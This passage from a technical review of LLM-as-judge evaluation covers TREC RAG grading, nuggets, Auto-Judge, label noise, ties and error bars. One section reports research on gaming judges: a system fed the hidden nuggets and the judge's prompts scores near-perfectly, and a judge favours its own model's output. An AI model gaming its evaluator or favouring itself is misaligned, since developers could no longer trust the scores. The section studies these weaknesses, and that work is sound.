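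One large disagreement in the published scores is probably due to missing data. Over the 22 topics, precision for the submission *webis-manual* averaged 0.08 when graded by assessors and 0.70 when graded by GPT-4o. The average number of sentences per answer also differs, at 1.7 in the assessors' results and 14.1 in GPT-4o's. Both human figures are about an eighth or a ninth of GPT-4o's, as we would expect if assessors had graded only two or three of the 22 answers and the rest had counted as zero.

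### Reviewing the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, about 15 per topic. On the topics graded from scratch, this reviewer agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences and with the assessors on 31%. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

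Like the rechecks of AggreFact and TRUE, the review covered only disagreements. If the reviewer had also accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, they would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all sentences graded from scratch and the assessors on about 70%. This gap is much smaller than the one between 51% and 31% on the disagreements alone, and it depends on one person's standard. The reviewer was more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors, giving "full support" to half of the reviewed sentences. Assessors had given "no support" to 47% of them, and GPT-4o had given "partial support" to about half.

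Llama-3.1-405B agreed with GPT-4o even more clearly, but it also tended to choose "partial support", so the agreement may reflect a shared bias. Thakur and colleagues found that the assessors and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. Assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence or confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists.

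The track has since kept human and model labels separate. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of support grades from human assessors and another from GPT-OSS-120B. The topics also became longer, describing several related interests in two or three sentences.

### Nuggets

Support grades do not show whether an answer leaves anything out. TREC checks this with nuggets, a method it introduced in 2003. Nuggets are short facts that a good answer should contain. They resemble the key facts used for summaries, but come from many passages and are labelled either "vital", meaning a good answer must include them, or "okay", meaning they are useful but not essential.

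In *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an assessor first reads the relevant passages for a topic and lists the nuggets. The same assessor then records whether each answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

One topic asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Here are five of the nuggets that GPT-4o drafted, with its verdicts on one answer:

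| Nugget | Importance | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged enslaved people for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade's scale | Vital | Yes |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

On these five alone, the answer scores 2/4 for vital nuggets and 2/5 for all nuggets. Partial matches earn nothing.

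Assessors wrote nuggets from scratch for 20 topics, which took about 2.5 hours per topic, and edited GPT-4o's drafts for another 36, which took about an hour per topic. They always checked the answers without seeing any model output. GPT-4o also checked the answers against the same nuggets. On the edited lists, it found full support for 27% of nuggets, while the assessors found full support for 36%. GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors about nuggets but more lenient about citations, so a judge's strictness on one task does not reliably predict its strictness on another.

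Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 submissions by human scores and by fully automatic scores, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.887 for the topics with edited nuggets and 0.727 for those with nuggets written from scratch. Fewer topics make a ranking noisier, but tau was still 0.826 with only 20 of the edited-nugget topics. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may come from assessors anchoring on the draft.

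### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A judge can rank systems well even if it is often wrong about individual answers. GPT-4o gave the same support grade as assessors working from scratch only 56% of the time, yet the ranking of submissions based on its grades and the ranking based on theirs had a tau of at least 0.79.

The nugget scores show the same gap. For the topics with edited nuggets, the fully automatic method had a tau of 0.887 for whole submissions but an average of only 0.490 for answers to the same topic. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 94% for submissions but about 75% for answers. The figure for answers is closer to what a pairwise judge benchmark measures. Pradeep and colleagues call their method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". The average tau within topics rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o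 checked the answers against the human-edited nuggets, so the automatic nugget lists caused much of the disagreement.

Rankings can be more reliable because random errors cancel out over many questions. Suppose that system A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 questions and system B to the other 40. Judge 1 is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. Judge 2 likes B's style, so it is right on 85% of the questions where B is better but only 60% of those where A is better. On average, their verdicts come out as follows:

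| | Right verdicts | Picks A | Picks B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 42 + 28 = 70 | 42 + 12 = 54 | 18 + 28 = 46 | A |
| Judge 2 | 36 + 34 = 70 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 24 + 34 = 58 | B |

Both judges are wrong on 30 questions, but only Judge 1 ranks the systems correctly. With 100 questions, Judge 1 would still fail to put A first about one time in five, by chance. With 1,000 questions from the same mix, it would almost never fail to put A first, although it would still be wrong about 30% of individual pairs. More questions would only make Judge 2 more likely to put B first.

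A developer choosing between two systems should therefore worry most about judge errors that favour one of them. But someone using a judge to pick the better of two answers, or to warn users about an unsupported answer, needs each judgement to be correct.

### The Auto-Judge resource

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) turned TREC's material into a shared test for LLM judges. The pilot data contain about 16,000 responses from the 2025 RAG, RAGTIME and DRAGUN tracks. In RAGTIME, systems write reports from news in several languages, and in DRAGUN they help readers assess a news article's credibility. Assessors covered only some of the topics, so they judged at most 3,456 responses, or about a fifth of the total. The number is lower if they skipped any submissions on those topics.

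Each judge receives the topics and the responses with their citations in a common format. It returns a ranking of the systems and can also return its nuggets and its labels for individual responses. Researchers can submit the judge as runnable software, so the organisers can retest it on new topics or with newer models. The organisers hide the systems' names and delay the release of the official scores, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training.

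The baseline judges rated each response from 0 to 3. The table gives Kendall's tau between their system rankings and the official rankings, which use nugget scores for RAG and RAGTIME.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length, no LLM | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The best judge for RAG had a tau of 0.51, which means it ordered about three-quarters of the system pairs correctly. It scored only 0.33 on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For DRAGUN, the program without an LLM had the highest tau, which Farzi and colleagues attribute to the different task.

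The RAGTIME column is weak evidence of agreement with people because the official scores come from Auto-ARGUE, an evaluator that runs on Llama-3.3-70B. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues note in *UNH @ Rag4Reports* that this reference contains very few human judgements. The resource can also measure agreement on individual labels and on pairs of responses, but the published baselines cover only system rankings.

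Tran and colleagues tested several judges of their own on the RAGTIME data. One checked each report against five required points. Its ranking had a tau of 0.67 with the official nugget scores but −0.05, no better than chance, with the official citation scores. A small model that checked only whether the first cited document supported each sentence had a lower tau with the nugget scores (0.25) and a higher one with the citation scores (0.53). Benchmark builders should therefore report completeness and citation support separately.

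### Circularity, self-preference and manipulated content

Farzi and colleagues designed Auto-Judge to support tests for three known weaknesses of LLM judges, but they report no results from such tests. Other studies provide some evidence on the first two.

Circularity arises when a RAG system uses the same methods as its judge. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a system called Crucible to test this. They gave it the human-written nuggets, which were supposed to stay hidden, and Auto-ARGUE's prompts, so that it could discard sentences the judge would reject. With both, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. This is an extreme case, since a real system would have to guess the nuggets. However, an LLM that drafts nuggets for a system may well produce many of the same ones as an LLM that drafts them for the assessors.

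Results from TREC 2025 are consistent with this. On RAGTIME, filtering citations with the judge's prompt raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions scored almost the same. On the RAG track, where people graded the citations, the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks and measures differ, so this comparison can't be used to determine how much of the gain was real. However, one team member found the filtered citations more faithful in a sample report.

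Circularity can also undo a judge's earlier validation. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) examines UMBRELA, an LLM judge of passage relevance, and systems that use an LLM judge to rank their passages. According to Dietz and colleagues, UMBRELA's tau with human rankings was 0.89 for the original systems. It fell to 0.63 when the systems reordered their passages using UMBRELA's labels, and to 0.38 among the top ten. The reordering also improved the results by human standards, so UMBRELA's scores reflected a real improvement, but its rankings no longer reliably identified the best systems.

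*Eval-Pair Matrix* measures self-preference by having several judges assess the same answers, which rules out differences in answer quality. Among answers that had avoided a planted false claim, the judge using the same model as the generator flagged 4.3 percentage points fewer than the other judges. Some of the other judges' extra flags may have been false alarms, but the difference would still favour a system judged by its own model.

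Auto-Judge lets the organisers alter the cited documents or add misleading passages before a judge reads them, to test how judges handle manipulated content. The track's proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge* by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, schedules these tests for the second year. For the first full round, the track set a submission deadline of 14 October 2026 and planned to compare the judges with manual assessments after the November conference.

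In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC (2026) describes automatic assessment as a research topic rather than accepted practice, and warns that correlation with past system rankings "is not sufficient to validate a new evaluation".

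## How label errors and ties carry over into pairs

The rechecks described so far counted wrong labels on individual responses. A derived pair depends on two labels, and one response can appear in several pairs, so the share of wrong pairs can be much higher than the share of wrong labels.

### Two labels, four outcomes

Suppose a benchmark builder pairs responses that annotators labelled clean (the winners) with responses they labelled flawed (the losers). Let m be the share of winners that contain an error, and w the share of losers that are actually clean. If the errors in the two labels are independent, the possible outcomes are as follows.

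| Winner is really | Loser is really | Probability | With m = 0.30, w = 0.05 | True order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Flawed | (1 − m)(1 − w) | 66.5% | As recorded |
| Flawed | Clean | mw | 1.5% | Reversed |
| Flawed | Flawed | m(1 − w) | 28.5% | Tie |
| Clean | Clean | (1 − m)w | 3.5% | Tie |

An m of 0.30 is not extreme, since the stricter recheck of RAGTruth's test responses implies about 0.4. Reversed pairs are rare because both labels have to be wrong. Most of the incorrect pairs are ties, which make up 32% of all pairs.

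A perfect judge that guesses on ties scores 66.5% plus half of 32%, or 82.5%, when it sees each pair in one order. Its consistent accuracy also depends on how it guesses:

| What a perfect judge does on a tie | Accuracy, averaged over both orders | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a new random guess each time | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| Picks by a feature unrelated to the labels, such as length | 82.5% | 82.5% |
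| Always picks the first response | 82.5% | 66.5% |

All three judges are equally good at finding errors, but their consistent accuracies differ by up to 16 points. A judge that correctly answered "tie" would also score 66.5% if the benchmark counted ties as wrong.

For an imperfect judge, let a be its accuracy on pairs that really have one clean and one flawed response. If it has no systematic preference on ties, its expected score in one order is

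score = 1/2 + (a − 1/2)(1 − m − w).

Label errors therefore pull every score towards 50%. With the values above, the factor 1 − m − w is 0.65, so a judge with a measured score of 75% would be right on about 88% of correctly labelled pairs. A true gap of 10 points between two judges would be measured as 6.5 points.

The formula holds even if the two labels' errors are related, such as when a difficult source misleads the annotators about both responses. The share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is always 1 − m − w. If every wrongly flagged loser were paired with a winner that had a missed error, 70% of pairs would be correctly ordered, 5% reversed and 25% tied, and the perfect judge would still score 82.5%.

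Machine-learning researchers call this kind of label noise mutual contamination, which *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines as the share of each recorded class that belongs to the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a result that the model with the best AUROC on the contaminated labels also has the best AUROC on the true ones. AUROC amounts to pairwise accuracy, so noisy pairs can still rank judges correctly, provided that the errors annotators missed are no different from the ones they found.

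### The same annotators, different generators

The values of m and w depend on the generators as well as the annotators. Suppose annotators miss the error in 30% of flawed responses and wrongly flag 2% of clean ones.

| Responses that are really flawed | m | w | Perfect judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 82% |

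Most bad pairs from weak generators have a winner with an error that annotators missed, while most from strong generators have a loser with nothing wrong, as also happens in corpora of mostly faithful summaries. Careful annotation of a modern generator's responses can therefore produce pairs as unreliable as those from 2023. If a benchmark builder has time for a second check, it is most useful on the winners when the generator is weak and on the losers when it is strong.

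Response length also matters when a single flagged sentence makes the whole response count as unfaithful. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of supported sentences, they mislabel 4% of fully supported two-sentence responses but 18% of ten-sentence ones. The responses that wrongly lose their pairs therefore tend to be long, which raises the scores of judges that prefer short responses.

### Where the model is too simple

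The model treats two flawed responses as tied, but one may be much worse than the other. Annotators probably notice glaring errors more often than subtle ones, so the recorded loser will often be the worse response. If the judge is supposed to pick the more faithful response, and the recorded loser is worse in 80% of the pairs with two flawed responses, a perfect judge scores 91% instead of 82.5%. If the only criterion is whether a response is fully faithful, those pairs remain ties.

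The assumption that missed errors resemble the ones annotators found is also doubtful. A judge that missed the same errors as the annotators and repeated their false alarms would score 100%, well above the perfect judge. Averaging bias would produce such shared misses if annotators and judges both accepted mostly accurate responses despite small errors.

### Simulated noise in TRIVIA+

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of label error change detectors' scores. They built TRIVIA+, a dataset of three models' answers to questions with source contexts of up to 94,000 characters. Human annotators labelled each sentence by majority vote. An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence contradicts the source or adds something not in it.

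Even after two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If there had been only two possible labels and their mistakes had been independent, agreement would have raised accuracy to about 92%, and probably higher with the four labels they used. The annotators therefore seem to have made some of the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per item in the first round, then dropped several of the less reliable annotators.

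They then replaced some of the final labels and scored the detectors again. In the three middle rows of the table, about 15% of the labels are wrong. The figures are accuracies on single answers.

| Test labels | LLM judge | Same judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final labels | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| All dissenting labels from randomly chosen annotators | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
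| Randomly chosen dissenting labels | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Random flips | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| An LLM's labels | – | 93.0% | 68.5% |

Random flips lowered the LLM judge's score by 8.5 points, but the chosen annotators' dissenting labels lowered it by only 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that people dissent on hard cases, where detectors make mistakes in both directions. The figures fit this explanation. If changing 15% of the labels lowered the score by only 2.5 points, the judge had been right on about 58% of the affected answers, little better than chance. The formula above may therefore overstate the effect of human mistakes on today's judges, though a judge that gets the hard cases right would lose the full amount the formula predicts.

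The last row is the most worrying for a benchmark. The LLM's labels were right 74.9% of the time and apparently came from the judge in the second column. Giving that judge three examples had little effect on its verdicts, so it scored 93.0% against its own labels, including the wrong ones. It led the fine-tuned model by 24.5 points on the LLM's labels but by 1.1 points on the final labels.

The random flips would affect derived pairs differently. About 35% of TRIVIA+ answers are unfaithful, so flipping 15% of all labels would make 9% of the recorded winners and 25% of the recorded losers wrong. A perfect judge would score about 83% on the resulting pairs.

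### Missed errors in medical answers

Even people with relevant training can miss most of the errors in a long answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The answers had no source context, so the labels concern factuality. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked each answer section by section. Of the 1,741 sections with factual claims and at least two annotators, annotators unanimously found an error in six and disagreed about 402.

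GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately reviewed 834 of them, mostly ones where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The table compares the first verdicts with the reviewers' decisions. Precision is the share of flags that the reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of confirmed errors that had been flagged.

| | Precision: experts | Recall: experts | Precision: fact-checkers | Recall: fact-checkers |
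|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |

The experts judged 13% of the flags to be wrong, so w is 0.13 for a single annotator's labels. Based on the published counts, m is roughly 0.35. A perfect judge would score about 76% on pairs of sections built from those labels, or about 72% using the fact-checkers' verdicts instead of the experts'.

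The review behind these estimates was not neutral. The reviewers saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which may have persuaded them of errors that were not there. They also counted some missing information and bad citations, which the annotators had not been asked to look for. But nobody reviewed most of the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed, so some errors probably remain. Among the reviewers, two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections they both saw, and two fact-checkers did so on 67%.

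Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of the judgements they made before reading any comments, the experts reported a major error. In another 12%, they said they would need to do more research first.

Without the review, GPT-5's precision would have been 2%, measured only against the sections on which all the annotators agreed, because they had passed nearly every section it flagged. GPT-5's flags helped to decide which sections the reviewers saw, so the table favours it. When Cecil and Freedman tested new runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, precision and recall were lower, but recall was still far above a single annotator's.

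Among answers with three or more sections, most of those that received the highest overall accuracy rating had an error in at least one section. A benchmark builder who used these ratings to choose error-free winners would have an m above 0.5, and a perfect judge could score no more than about 75%.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers on maternal and mental health. Medical experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 flagged in sections recorded as correct. Some were outside MedExpert's original scope, such as a misclassified cheese. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

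### Forced choices

So far, a tie has meant a pair that the labels wrongly present as having a winner. Ties also arise when people find two responses equally good. If the form has no tie option, they have to choose one anyway, and may do so at random or by something minor such as length.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. An earlier version of the paper separates three reasons for variation in human ratings that an ordinary label mixes together: people interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, and have to pick one option when several seem reasonable.

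Suppose one response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, the two are equally good in the other 40, and people who have to choose always take the longer response in those 40. Judge X picks the better response in 57 of the 60 pairs and the shorter response in the other 40, so it matches 57 labels. Judge Y picks the better response in 48 of the 60 and the longer response in the other 40, so it matches 88. If either choice counted as correct for the equally good pairs, X would score 97 and Y would still score 88.

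Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using these sets of acceptable verdicts. Old forced-choice labels don't record which other verdicts the annotator would have accepted, but pointwise labels can partly supply this information. For two responses with no marked errors, a benchmark builder can accept only "tie", and for two that differ by one disputed span, either "tie" or the response without the span.

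### Dropping ties or scoring them

Many benchmark builders drop ties, which makes the remaining set easier. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, a judge that scores 80% with the ties removed would score 72.5% if they were kept and assigned arbitrary winners.

Ties can be far more common than that. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined translations in which experts had marked errors. Between 42% and 53% of the pairs had equal scores, depending on the languages, and in most of those pairs neither translation had an error. As generators improve, they produce more error-free output and so more ties, which means that dropping ties discards a growing share of the data.

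Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy score that counts a tie as a possible right answer:

accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_human + T_judge + T_both).

C is the number of pairs where people and the judge pick the same winner, and D is the number where they pick opposite winners. The three T terms are the numbers of pairs that only people, only the judge, and both call a tie.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, people label 25 as ties. Judge A never declares a tie and picks the right winner in 60 of the other 75. Judge B correctly identifies 20 of the 25 ties. Of the 75 pairs with a winner, it picks the right one in 55 and the wrong one in 10, and calls the other 10 ties.

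| Rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop human ties, count the judge's ties as wrong | 60/75 = 80% | 55/75 = 73% |
| Count ties as a possible right answer | 60/100 = 60% | 75/100 = 75% |

Judge A is better for someone who must always choose a response, and Judge B for someone who wants to know whether a new system is really an improvement.

Reward models return finely graded scores that almost never tie, so the second rule would treat them unfairly. To correct this, Deutsch and colleagues use tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. A benchmark builder should choose the threshold on separate pairs, because choosing it on the test pairs would inflate the result.

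More generous rules are easy to exploit. Girrbach and colleagues found that counting a judge's ties as correct raised agreement, for example to 92.6%, but a judge that always answered "tie" would score 100% under this rule. Leaving out groups in which a metric ties everything is also risky. Deutsch and colleagues greatly improved one translation metric's apparent results just by rounding its scores. The rounding created ties in difficult groups, which removed those groups from the average.

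### How consistent people are

Asking people which response they prefer avoids having to derive a winner from two labels, but people often disagree about close pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) measures this with SAGE, a test of consistency that needs no correct answers. SAGE has 650 questions with six responses each, written by six models of very different ability in the easy version and all by Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. For 50 of the questions, 20 graduate-level annotators also compared the responses.

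| Verdict changed between the two orders | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent LLM judge | 7.2% | 25.0% |

The comparison is unfair to people because a different annotator judged each order. The human figure combines the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between two people, while Gemini's compares one model with itself. Ties were allowed, so a tie in one order and a win in the other also counted as a change. On SciArena, researchers who rejudged their own pairs were much more consistent than two colleagues judging the same pair.

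The human figures are more useful for estimating how reliable a single vote is. If two people disagree on 33.2% of pairs and ties are ignored, one person's vote matches the majority view at most 79% of the time on average. A judge that always picked the majority view could score no more than about 79% against single votes on the hard pairs and about 92% on the easy ones. Using pairs from one strong generator removes the generator confound, but single votes are least reliable on those pairs.

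SAGE also shows that LLM judges' own scores are a weak basis for derived pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores for two responses matched its direct comparison on 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. Ties between the separate scores probably explain much of the difference.

Among the 13 LLMs tested, less consistent judges tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate if it has a stable bias, such as a preference for longer responses, and a benchmark needs correct labels to detect that bias.

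### Sampling error on a split

Even with perfect labels, a score on a few hundred pairs is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s measured on n independent items as

SE = √[s(1 − s) / n],

with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way. For 60% accuracy on 250 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 54% to 66%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this approximation can fail with fewer than a few hundred items, so it is barely adequate for a split of this size and unsuitable for a subset of 50 pairs.

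Pairs that share a source context are not independent, because a judge that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, estimates how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the average number of pairs per context and ρ is the correlation between results on the same context. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. For ContextualJudgeBench's 244 conciseness pairs for summaries, k is about 2.1. At 60% accuracy, the interval grows from 6.1 points either way to 7.1 if ρ is 0.3, and to 8.9 if ρ is 1.

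The effect is larger when a builder forms every pair from a few labelled inputs. With 250 pairs from about 31 inputs, k is 8, and a ρ of 0.3 widens the interval to almost 11 points either way. Label errors cluster in the same way, since one missed error in a response can spoil every pair that response wins.

Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had about 16 questions per passage. Resampling whole contexts with all their pairs, instead of single pairs, is a simple way to get the right confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this.

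When two judges are tested on the same pairs, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each pair. Suppose one judge scores 60% and another 67% on the same 250 pairs. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of 8.4 points and could be due to chance. If the judges' results have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences reduces the margin to 6.0 points, which is smaller than the gap.

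Adding pairs reduces sampling error but not label error. With m at 0.30 and w at 0.05, a perfect judge that guesses on ties would score about 82.5% even on a million pairs. These label errors also shrink the gaps between judges to 65% of their true size, so a builder needs about 2.4 times as many pairs to detect a given difference.
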